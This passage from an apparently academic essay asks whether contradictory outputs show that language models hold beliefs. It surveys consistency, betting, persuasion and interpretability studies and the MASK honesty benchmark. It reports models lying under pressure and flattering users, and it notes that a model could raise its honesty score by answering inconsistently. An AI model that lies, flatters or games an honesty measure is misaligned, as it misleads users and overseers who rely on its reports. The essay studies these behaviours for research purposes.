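This has the same form as before, with α − β in place of α. If z is 0.6, the betting fragment has a degree of belief of about 0.36, so the model leans towards "yes" in its reports and towards "no" in its bets. Yet the formula with one number fits perfectly, and it describes the model as having one belief and being cautious about betting.

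The weaker models did show something like this, often needing a higher degree of belief to act when the prompt described the action as a bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model relies on one hidden state but translates it onto a different scale for each kind of prompt. In the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the differences largely disappeared, and its choices changed close to the degree of belief specified in the instructions, so there is little left for a second fragment to explain.

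The experiment also used the same profile in all 16 prompts about a patient, whereas Lewis relied on different beliefs on the train and on Nassau Street. This design would not detect a model that used a claim when answering a student's question and its denial when writing a business plan. It also did not collect the model's probability that the patient does *not* have kidney disease. A model that gave 0.8 to the disease and 0.8 to its absence would look perfectly consistent, though it would fail the test by Miani and colleagues, in which people rated both a claim and its denial.

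### Branching after the reasoning

The results so far describe a model, meaning a fixed set of learned parameters. But models often write out their reasoning before answering, and since the program picks words at random, two runs of the same model can reason differently about the same patient. Smolin and Wilder therefore tested whether answers depend on the run.

They used Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, with 30 cases in each domain. For each case, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning, with a prompt that did not ask for a number. They then went back to the end of each piece and collected five independent estimates of the probability, which makes

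30 × 5 × 5 = 750

estimates per model and domain. If the reasoning made no difference, two estimates that followed the same piece would be no more alike than two that followed different pieces. In fact, differences between pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the estimates for a given case.

In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder used 20 pieces of reasoning per case and collected all 16 outputs after each. They again predicted decisions from reports and reports from decisions, but compared evidence from the same piece of reasoning with evidence from a different piece about the same case. Evidence from a different piece usually still predicted better than chance, so runs of one model tend to agree. Evidence from the same piece generally predicted better, sometimes much better.

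Written reasoning can thus keep a run's answers consistent. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) instead tested a model that had to keep a choice secret, in a version of twenty questions where the model picks an object and answers yes or no while a user tries to guess it. The chosen object shifted from turn to turn unless the researchers included it in the text. This is less surprising than it would be in a person, since a model that has only the conversation to work from must reconstruct its choice at each turn, and several objects may fit the answers so far.

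Instability within a run can also be temporary. *From Drift to Coherence* describes models that researchers repeatedly asked for sequences of answers to multiple-choice questions. The models' probabilities fluctuated at first but settled as the sequence went on.

### Bets against stated beliefs

Models look much less consistent in a paper by Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*. One test measures how models revise their degrees of belief given new evidence. Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.2 probability of having diabetes, then reads a test result that is four times as likely if she has it as if she does not. The odds should rise from 1:4 to 1:1, making the new probability 0.5. If the model answers 0.8, it is off by 0.3. Pal and colleagues report that the probabilities models stated after seeing evidence differed from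 the correct updates of their earlier ones by an average of up to 30 per cent.

Such a gap means that the model's answers do not all fit one coherent set of degrees of belief. It is not yet a pair of contradictory beliefs, because the two probabilities are based on different evidence.

Tests of action are closer to the functionalist's concern. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, a later version of the paper, reports such tests on seven models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers asked each model for the probability of future events listed on the forecasting site Metaculus. In a separate prompt, they gave the model the odds from the site's forecasters and told it to bet in line with its own beliefs. No model bet on the side its stated belief favoured in more than 79 per cent of cases, and strong models such as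 the GPT series often bet against their stated beliefs in a majority of cases. In a simpler exercise with a fair coin, every model except Gemma always chose the right side, so most could apparently handle the task.

When Pal and colleagues changed how the model was supposed to value its winnings, the directions of its bets had a correlation of around 90 per cent with those of its earlier bets. The bets agreed with each other but often conflicted with the model's reports. A defender of partition would predict this if one fragment guided the reports and another guided the bets.

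There are two simpler explanations. One is that the odds are evidence. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.7 and then reads that forecasters give it 0.9 has a reason to change its estimate, whatever the prompt says about the model's beliefs. The other is that the better bet can be on the less likely outcome. If the model keeps its estimate of 0.7 when the market price is 0.9, a bet on "yes" costs 90 cents and is worth 70, while a bet on "no" costs 10 cents and is worth 30. A model that bets on the outcome it thinks more likely will choose "yes" and, if the scoring is the same as for the coin, count as inconsistent. A fair coin doesn't test for this mistake, because neither side is more likely.

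Smolin and Wilder's bets avoid the first problem, because a prize of 19 points gives no information about anyone's kidneys. Their formula also allows for the second problem. A model that bets only on outcomes it thinks likely would have an unusual betting threshold, which α would account for. The same behaviour can therefore count as inconsistent in one study and as the predictable effect of a single belief in the other.

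Pal and colleagues found a weaker mismatch when models could look things up. They gave each model trivia questions and a search tool that it was supposed to use only if it was unsure. Models generally searched more often when their confidence was low, but the connection was modest, and Mistral's stated confidence had almost no connection to how often it searched.

Something similar happens when the sensible thing is to say nothing. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence is informative, but that they keep answering even when mistakes are very costly. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and declining to answer scores 0. A model that is 60 per cent confident and answers anyway can expect

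0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9 = −3

points. This need not involve a second belief either. The model may have one degree of belief and fail to adjust its threshold for answering.

### Answers under pressure

Other studies keep the question the same and change its context. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, added misleading context to 995 questions that the model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had answered correctly 30 times out of 30, and its accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 33.8 per cent. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until the context included a conversation in which other speakers agreed that the answer was Jacob Palis.

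That large fall comes from a pilot study of one model. In their main tests, Xu and colleagues used four models and asked whether a fact is more secure when the model also knows related facts. They gave each fact a score,

score = f × (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ)^(1/m)

where f is how often the model answers the main question correctly and f₁ to fₘ are the same for m neighbouring facts, about eight on average. If a model always gets the main answer right but gets two neighbours right 90 and 40 per cent of the time, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. They then compared the 35 per cent of facts with the highest scores and the 35 per cent with the lowest. All of these were facts on which the model had been right every time. The table shows how far accuracy fell when the model read what other speakers had said:

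| Model | Fall for high-scoring facts | Fall for low-scoring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

So a model that had given the same answer 30 times could still change it, and more easily if it was unreliable about related matters. But the other speakers' false answer is still evidence, and people also defer to a group that seems confident. Lewis's case was different because getting on a train gave him no reason to change his mind about where the railway ran.

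In some of these tests, the model's errors are harder to excuse because the added text gives no evidence for the wrong answer. If the right answer is Newton, for example, the other speakers might discuss true facts about Leibniz without mentioning the question. If the model then answers "Leibniz", the text has prompted that answer only by mentioning him. Bendaña and Mandelbaum predicted that irrelevant surroundings would affect people's beliefs in this way. The wrong answer may still be a slip rather than a second belief, unless the model goes on to rely on it.

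Another common test is to have a user contradict the model directly. Of the seven models Pal and colleagues tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the best at keeping answers they had high confidence in and changing the others, while the two Gemini models did no better than the small open ones. *Vulnerability of LLMs’ Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found that when the very small Llama 3.2 3B gave way to persuasion, it did so on the first attempt in 82.5 per cent of cases. Further training on persuasive attacks made GPT-4o mini resist almost every time but hardly helped the Llama models.

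Pal and colleagues found that having models state their confidence made them more consistent, while *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* found that it made them easier to persuade. These findings could both be right. Pal and colleagues count a model as consistent if it gives up doubtful answers more readily than confident ones, and a model could do this while giving up more answers overall.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, wanted to know in advance which beliefs would give way. They studied 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters. Their example is a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is as strong as its belief about Paris but less stable.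 They define the stability of a belief P as

γ(P) = the share of claims x, among those the model does not reject, for which Pr(P given x) stays above the threshold for belief

To estimate these probabilities, they trained a classifier on the model's internal states instead of asking it questions. Beliefs about where cities are had an average stability of about 0.88 in the typical model, compared with 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines.

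They then compared pairs of beliefs to which a model gave nearly the same probability, and challenged each belief three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's support for the less stable belief moved more on average. This result is only suggestive, because the margin of error for the difference included zero in 24 of the 36. The test counted movement in either direction, so it doesn't show how often a model abandoned its answer.

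The hardest test of this kind uses claims that people almost never give up. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) argued with models about basic commitments in science, history, geography, biology and mathematics. (Ganapini is the philosopher who tests whether a state is a belief by how it reacts to a conflict.) Most models failed to keep a stable view. According to the abstract, some recent models resisted better but eventually gave way. However, a supplement to another version of the paper reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 resisted in all five subjects, partly by repairing contradictions. Newer models do better in both versions, but the versions differ on whether the best ones still fail.

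### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. In 2024, Zhu and Griffiths found in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that models often broke the laws of probability, making systematic errors like people's. Pal and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, while Smolin and Wilder included two versions of GPT-5.6 and found that consistency rose with general ability. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues similarly found in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* that larger models follow the theorem more closely when they update their beliefs.

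A model's ability only partly explains its consistency. In Pal and colleagues' tests, the average correlation between a model's consistency and its performance on the task was 0.51, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. Dies and colleagues found no consistent relation between a model's size and the stability of its beliefs. They only tested models released between February 2024 and March 2025, so their results do not show whether the newest models are more stable.

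How well a model's actions match its confidence also depends on how researchers measure that confidence. Pal and colleagues used three methods: asking the model for a probability, counting how often it repeats an answer, and reading off the probabilities it assigns to words such as "yes" and "no". The average match, where 1 is perfect, was 0.61 for repeated answers, 0.47 for word probabilities and 0.36 for asking. Yet asking predicted whether an answer was right about as well as counting repeated answers did, so a report of confidence can be accurate without being what guides the model's actions. Pal and colleagues accept that perhaps none of the three methods measures the belief on which a model acts. Smolin and Wilder reduce this problem by inferring the belief from many outputs at once.

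The strictness of the researchers' standard can make even more difference. Dies and colleagues measured probabilities for two claims, separately and together, and checked whether they exactly obeyed the laws of the logic they used. No more than 0.21 per cent of pairs passed for any model and subject. But the typical adjustment needed to make a pair coherent was only 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for definitions. Smolin and Wilder's concordance is more lenient because it depends only on the order of the cases, so a model that understated every probability by half could get a perfect score.

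The most direct way to measure contradiction is to ask a model the same question repeatedly and compare its answers. The questions should be ones where ambiguous wording or a lack of preference could not explain contradictory answers. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) did this and found that frontier models, the most capable of their time, rarely contradicted themselves. Models that researchers had trained further on a narrow task, often to study bad behaviour, typically contradicted themselves a great deal, taking incompatible positions on subjects such as AI safety and their own ability to introspect.

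## What do contradictory outputs show about what a language model believes?

Suppose a student asks a chatbot whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and it correctly answers no. Later a travel company asks the same chatbot to write a brochure, and the brochure says that the wall is visible from the Moon. The chatbot has now both denied and affirmed this claim, which we can call p. Suppose also that each request gets the same answer every time it is repeated, so the difference does not come from randomness in how the chatbot chooses words.

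If a person did this, we would suspect that she didn't mean what she wrote in the brochure. That could be true of the chatbot too, but a more radical possibility is that it has no beliefs at all.

### Does a language model believe anything?

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gave an early argument for the radical view. When someone types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the model adds "Neil Armstrong", Shanahan holds that the person is really asking which words are likely to come next in human writing. The model completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star" in the same way, and nobody would say that it therefore knows a fact about the world. A model may contain knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but an encyclopedia doesn't believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

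Shanahan distinguishes the model from the system that engineers build around it, such as a chatbot. He thinks it makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, but that a simple question-answering system has none because it cannot check its words against anything outside its text. He does not rule out beliefs in richer systems, and current agents that browse the web, run code and test the results are much richer than the question-answering system he described.

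Shanahan's argument does not depend on contradictions. On his view, a model that always gave the same answer about the wall would still only be predicting words. Whether a model's outputs contradict each other is therefore weak evidence for or against his argument.

Millière and Buckner (2026) argue in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that we can't conclude that a model only predicts words just because its first stage of training rewarded it for predicting words. They call this inference the redescription fallacy. It ignores later training, which rewards other things, and it mistakes the goal that shaped a system for a full description of it. Functionalists have a further reason to reject the inference. If a state is a belief because of its causal role, we have to find out what the model's states do, and we can't learn that from the training goal.

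Josh Batson, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, compares a language model that contradicts itself to a book. If page 5 says that pizza is the best food and page 17 says that pasta is, he thinks it is a mistake to ask what the book really thinks. Similarly, different parts of a model may have produced its contradictory answers, with nothing to coordinate them. Batson made these remarks to MIT Technology Review in January 2026, and The Decoder reports them in *AI models don't have a unified "self"*.

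A language model resembles a book full of contradictions in that it learns from text by many people who disagree with one another. But the sentences in a book do not combine with anything to produce actions. A chatbot that tells a student that the Great Wall is invisible from the Moon may also mark the opposite answer wrong in a quiz, or advise a film-maker to cut a scene that shows the wall from there. No book could pass Smolin and Wilder's test, in which a single hidden degree of belief predicted 16 kinds of output. How closely a model resembles a book therefore has to be measured, and may differ between models and between subjects.

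The milder form of denial is that the chatbot was only playing a part when it wrote the brochure. To test this, the company could ask the chatbot, in the same conversation, whether to promise a refund to any customer who proves the brochure wrong. If the chatbot advises against the promise because the wall is not visible, it was only playing a part. If it recommends the promise as a cheap way to win customers' trust, p is guiding its advice as a belief would.

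### The banana experiment

Batson's remarks draw on research into how models process facts. According to The Decoder, Anthropic found that its model Claude has one mechanism for knowing that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one for confirming that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. This sounds like a partition that researchers have observed inside a model.

Anthropic's own account is more limited. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered yes, and when they changed "yellow" to "red", it answered no. They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did.

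The researchers instead found two sets of attention heads, which are components that carry information from one place in a text to another. They called one set concordance heads, which responded when the colour in the question matched the banana, and the other discordance heads, which responded when it did not. To check that these heads affected the answer, the researchers left the word "yellow" in the question but weakened the signal for yellow going into the heads and added a signal for red. The answer changed from yes to no. The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, apparently by recognizing numbers that are 5 apart, without first calculating 23.

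Kamath and colleagues describe their conclusion as preliminary, and take it to support the view that models use distinct mechanisms to check answers and to compute them. But they did not show that the two mechanisms are unconnected, and the checking heads use some of the model's information about bananas. They also found no contradiction, since the model gave the right answer about both colours.

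They also point out that people take similar shortcuts. Someone can see that 24 × 4 is not 1,023,331 without working out the product. We wouldn't conclude that she has two separate beliefs about 24 × 4. For a functionalist, the causal role is what matters, and several mechanisms may together realize one belief, including one for answering questions and another for checking statements.

Two mechanisms would count as two fragments only if they could disagree and each then guided its own range of behaviour. Researchers could test this by altering the mechanism that names colours until the model output "blue" when asked the colour of bananas. If it still labelled "Bananas are yellow" as true, they could have it write instructions for a fruit-sorting robot and see which colour the instructions used. An access table for this model would have contradictory information in two rows, one for naming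 colours and one for judging statements about them.

### What each response predicts inside the model

Researchers have already altered a language model's internal states to find out what it represents. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a study of Othello-GPT, a language model that learned only from lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers trained a second program, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. A probe might pick up information that the model never uses, so the researchers altered the activity that the probe had identified. The model then chose moves as if the board had changed.

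A similar study of the chatbot would need more than one probe. Let h be the list of numbers that describes the model's internal activity, and w a list of weights that the probe has learned. A simple probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results to get a score:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Suppose that a score above 0 means that the model believes p, and a score below 0 means that it believes not-p. The probe can then never find both beliefs, because no number is both above and below 0. To look for contradictory beliefs, researchers would have to search separately for a state that works like the belief that p and one that works like the belief that not-p. If they found both, each response would make different predictions:

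| Response | Active while the model writes the brochure | Effect of removing the state for not-p |
|---|---|---|
| The model is playing a part | The state for not-p, and no belief that p | The model stops warning the company about the claim |
| Partition | Only the state for p | The answer to the student changes, but the brochure does not |
| Undivided view | Both states | Conclusions that depended on not-p disappear, even within the brochure conversation |
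| Statistical roles | Both states, if they conflict in the same decision | The brochure becomes more likely to affirm p |

The last two rows can both apply to the same model. The undivided view requires both states to be available in the same conversation, and statistical roles explain how each could affect what the model writes. Removing the state for p should then make the model less likely to affirm p, and removing the state for not-p should make it more likely to.

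The banana experiment gives some idea of such effects. Increasing the output of a single head changed the model's answer, and increasing the output of several together had a stronger effect. But these heads are parts of a mechanism, not beliefs. The signals for a plausible statement and a false one were also never active together in the original prompts, so there was no conflict to observe.

Removing a state may not show clearly what it did. Goldstein and Levinstein mention evidence that Othello-GPT relies on rules of thumb as well as its representation of the board. Similarly, a chatbot trained on many brochures that mention the wall and the Moon together might keep writing the sentence after losing any state that worked like a belief.

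### Which entity has the beliefs?

A trained model can take part in thousands of conversations at once, and information from one need not be available in the others. So although we have been discussing what "the model" or "the chatbot" believes, the student and the company may not have been talking to the same thing.

The philosopher David Chalmers considers several candidates for what a user of a language model is talking to. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists them as the model itself, the machines that run it, "virtual instances" of the model that may be spread over several machines, and the thread of a single conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours virtual entities tied to a conversation's memory thread. He says they have "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether these are real beliefs. *Are LLMs persisting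 interlocutors* recounts his comparison with a shopping cart on Amazon's website. The customer sees one cart, although computers around the world keep track of its contents.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) think three candidates for a mind are strongest. They include the virtual instance because the model's attention mechanism connects earlier and later parts of a conversation somewhat as memory connects a person's thoughts. The other two are personas, or characters a model can take on, such as a helpful assistant or a villain. An instance-persona exists within one virtual instance, while a model-persona belongs to the model and can appear in many conversations.

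Whether the chatbot has contradictory beliefs depends on which of these is the believer. The table assumes that each conversation has one virtual instance, and that the contradictory outputs express beliefs:

| Where the contradiction occurs | Trained model | Conversation | Instance-persona | Model-persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two conversations, same persona | One believer | Two | Two | One |
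| Two conversations, different personas | One | Two | Two | Two |
| One conversation, same persona | One | One | One | One |
| One conversation, different personas | One | One | Two | Two |

Where the table's entry is "two", the contradiction is a disagreement between two believers, each of whom may be consistent. Only a contradiction within one conversation and one persona belongs to a single believer on every view. Even then, the believer may have changed its mind between the two statements.

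Lewis's fragments shared his desires, which was a reason to treat Lewis himself as the believer. Two conversations with a chatbot usually have less in common. The student's request gives the chatbot the goal of explaining something, while the company's gives it the goal of attracting customers. The case for two believers is therefore stronger here than it was for Lewis.

Another argument for attributing beliefs within a conversation starts from Grace Helton's requirement that believers be able to update their beliefs. A model's parameters are usually fixed after training, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that it can still meet this requirement by learning from the text it is given. If the student pastes in an astronaut's report, the chatbot can revise its answer for the rest of that conversation. They suggest that the model's temporary activity during a conversation could then include beliefs,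 even if the information stored in its parameters does not count as belief.

Smolin and Wilder quote a definition by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025), on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. To choose between the trained model and each conversation as the believer, we could apply this definition to both and see which predictions are better. Smaller units avoid contradiction more easily, however. If every sentence had its own believer, no believer would contradict itself, but we could not predict anything from its beliefs. So a conversation should count as a believer only if what the chatbot says early on helps to predict what it does later. In Smolin and Wilder's branching test it often did, but separate runs of the same model also tended to agree, so we cannot ignore the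 trained model either.

### Representations without stable dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein reach different conclusions about two requirements for belief. They think there is strong evidence that language models meet one of them, which is representing the world. They consider five conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation. A model's internal states must carry information about the world, affect behaviour, combine in sensible reasoning, have the same relations to one another as the things they represent, and result from a process of selection. Othello-GPT meets the first two conditions for the squares on its board. As evidence for the fourth, they cite a study in which GPT-3 saw the numerical codes for some shades of red and could then work out the codes for shades of blue.

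Goldstein and Levinstein think it is an open question whether language models have stable dispositions to act. Coding agents can divide a large task into smaller ones, write and test programs, and try again when a plan fails, which is hard to describe without mentioning beliefs and goals. But users set these goals, and the agents they describe start each session without any memory of the last. Training may also have given the models habits that depend on the wording of the prompt, without a unified set of goals behind those habits.

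Goldstein and Levinstein think unstable outputs may be the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires, and they suggest two replies. One is that each session creates a separate agent, so an agent playing chess in one session has no interest in poetry, even if the same model writes only poetry in another. The other is that the model has a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes.

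On the first of these replies, the agent that wrote the brochure may really believe that the wall is visible from the Moon. On the second, the model never believed this and told the company what it wanted to hear. If the second reply is right, the contradiction should disappear when the model has no reason to please anybody, for example when both users offer a reward only for the truth. It should remain if there are two agents with different beliefs. Since almost any answer pleases somebody, defenders of the second reply should say in advance which answer would please a given user.

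Contradictory outputs are a more serious problem on some theories than on others. Interpretationists hold that having beliefs is just behaving in ways that beliefs and desires explain well, so disorganized behaviour counts directly against belief. Representationalists also require the right internal states, which researchers can examine far more closely in a model than in a brain. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore expect the question to be easier for representationalists to answer. But a representation that guides the answer to one prompt and has no effect on the next may not play the causal role of a belief.

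### Do rules of coherence apply to models?

Even if a chatbot has both beliefs about the wall, whether anything is wrong with that is a separate question. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she breaks a rule that applies to her, while a toaster is arational because no such rule applies to it.

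They argue that coherence rules apply to some language models and not to others. Their argument about which models have beliefs can be set out as follows:

1. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas an imagining is not.
2. During the first stage of training, a model's internal states have only to help it predict text.
3. By that standard, a false state that helps to predict text is not defective.
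4. So the states of a model that has had only this training are not beliefs, even if they represent the world.
5. Later training can reward a model for being truthful.
6. Truth can then become part of the standard for its internal states, so they can be beliefs.

This argument leads to Shanahan's conclusion about a model that has only learned to predict text, but it leaves open the possibility that a chatbot with further training has beliefs. Shanahan thought his point held even after such training.

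Step 6 is the most doubtful. The people who rate a model's answers reward what seems true to them, even when it isn't, and they also reward helpfulness and concision. Hofweber and colleagues hold that an accurate picture of the world is not yet a belief if it serves only to help predict text. One could similarly object that, after further training, the picture serves only to help earn rewards. They can reply that truthfulness now helps earn the reward, but that makes truth a standard more clearly for what the model says than for each of its internal states.

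The argument makes belief depend on a state's history, so a causal-functional theory need not accept it. Suppose two models have identical parameters, but one got them from training that rewarded truthfulness and the other got them by an improbable accident while training on text alone. Their states have the same effects, so an ordinary functionalist should say that both models have beliefs or that neither does. The argument fits better with teleo-functionalism, if training counts as a process of selection.

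Whichever theory is right, coherence rules apply to the beliefs of a single believer. If each conversation is a separate believer, the chatbot's two statements about the wall don't break these rules, just as two people don't break them by disagreeing. At least one of the statements is false, so the chatbot has still made a factual error.

### When is a contradiction a lie?

These questions affect how researchers measure honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) aims to distinguish lying from being mistaken. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intention of getting someone to accept it as true. To apply this definition, researchers must first find out what the model believes.

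The benchmark has 1,500 examples. In each, one prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement. Separate prompts ask about the same fact three times without any pressure. If the fact is a yes-or-no matter, two indirect questions check that the answers fit together. Another language model then works out what each reply commits the model to, and the results lead to one of these verdicts:

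| Answers without pressure | Statement under pressure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Agrees with them | Honest |
| Consistent | Contradicts them | Lie |
| Consistent | Evasive | Not a lie |
| Inconsistent, or the model doesn't know | Anything | No belief, so not a lie |

Among ten leading models of early 2025, the proportion of lies ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. When the researchers checked 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic verdicts 86.4 per cent of the time. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but not more honest.

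Because inconsistent answers never count as lies, a model can improve its honesty score by being inconsistent. Suppose two models each say something false under pressure in 50 of 100 examples, after giving the true answer at least once without pressure. The first has consistent beliefs, so it tells 50 lies and gets an honesty score of 50 per cent. The second gives inconsistent answers in 20 of the 50, so it tells only 30 lies and scores 70 per cent. Ren and colleagues make this effect visible by also reporting how often each model was explicitly honest, which was never more than 46 per cent of the examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6 per cent, so it was evasive or had no consistent belief in at least 27.4 per cent.

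These verdicts mean something different under each response to contradictory beliefs. If models have no beliefs, none of them has ever lied, and the benchmark measures only the effect of pressure on what they say. If a model is playing a part, the verdict depends on whether it is also trying to mislead someone. Ren and colleagues left out obvious fiction for this reason. A false claim in a brochure that real customers will read is much more plausibly a lie than a false line in a play.

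Partition raises a more difficult problem, because the request for a brochure might activate a fragment in which the wall is visible from the Moon. The chatbot would then be saying what it believes in that context. It would be mistaken rather than lying, but the benchmark would still record a lie. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that offer new evidence, so that the model would have no reason to change its mind. But the active fragment can change without new evidence, as Lewis's did when he boarded a train. Ren and colleagues also report that models acknowledged their lies when asked. This is some evidence for lying, although asking about the statement could itself reactivate the fragment in which the wall isn't visible.

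On the undivided view, the model might believe both p and not-p while it writes the brochure. The benchmark allows only one belief, so it would record either none or whichever one the neutral questions elicited. If it recorded one, it could classify the model as lying for saying something that the model also believes. The model would be saying something it believes to be false, which is part of the usual definition of a lie, but that definition was not written for speakers who also believe the statement is true.

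If beliefs have statistical roles, the verdict may depend on luck. Suppose the model's states make it answer "no" to a neutral question with probability 0.7, independently each time. If all five answers must agree before the benchmark assigns a belief, the probability that it does so is

0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.17

The same model would therefore have "no belief" roughly 83 per cent of the time and could be lying the rest of the time, although nothing about it had changed.

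How to interpret a contradiction also depends on what counts as the believer. The benchmark compares a statement from one conversation with answers from others. If each conversation is a separate believer, a disagreement between them doesn't show that any of them lied. The comparison can still provide indirect evidence, since separate runs of a model tend to agree. Researchers could get better evidence by borrowing Smolin and Wilder's branching method. They would copy the brochure conversation just before the chatbot mentions the wall, let the original continue, and ask the copy what it would advise if an error would cost the company money. If the copy consistently relied on the wall being invisible, it would be much harder to attribute the false sentence in the brochure to another believer or another fragment.
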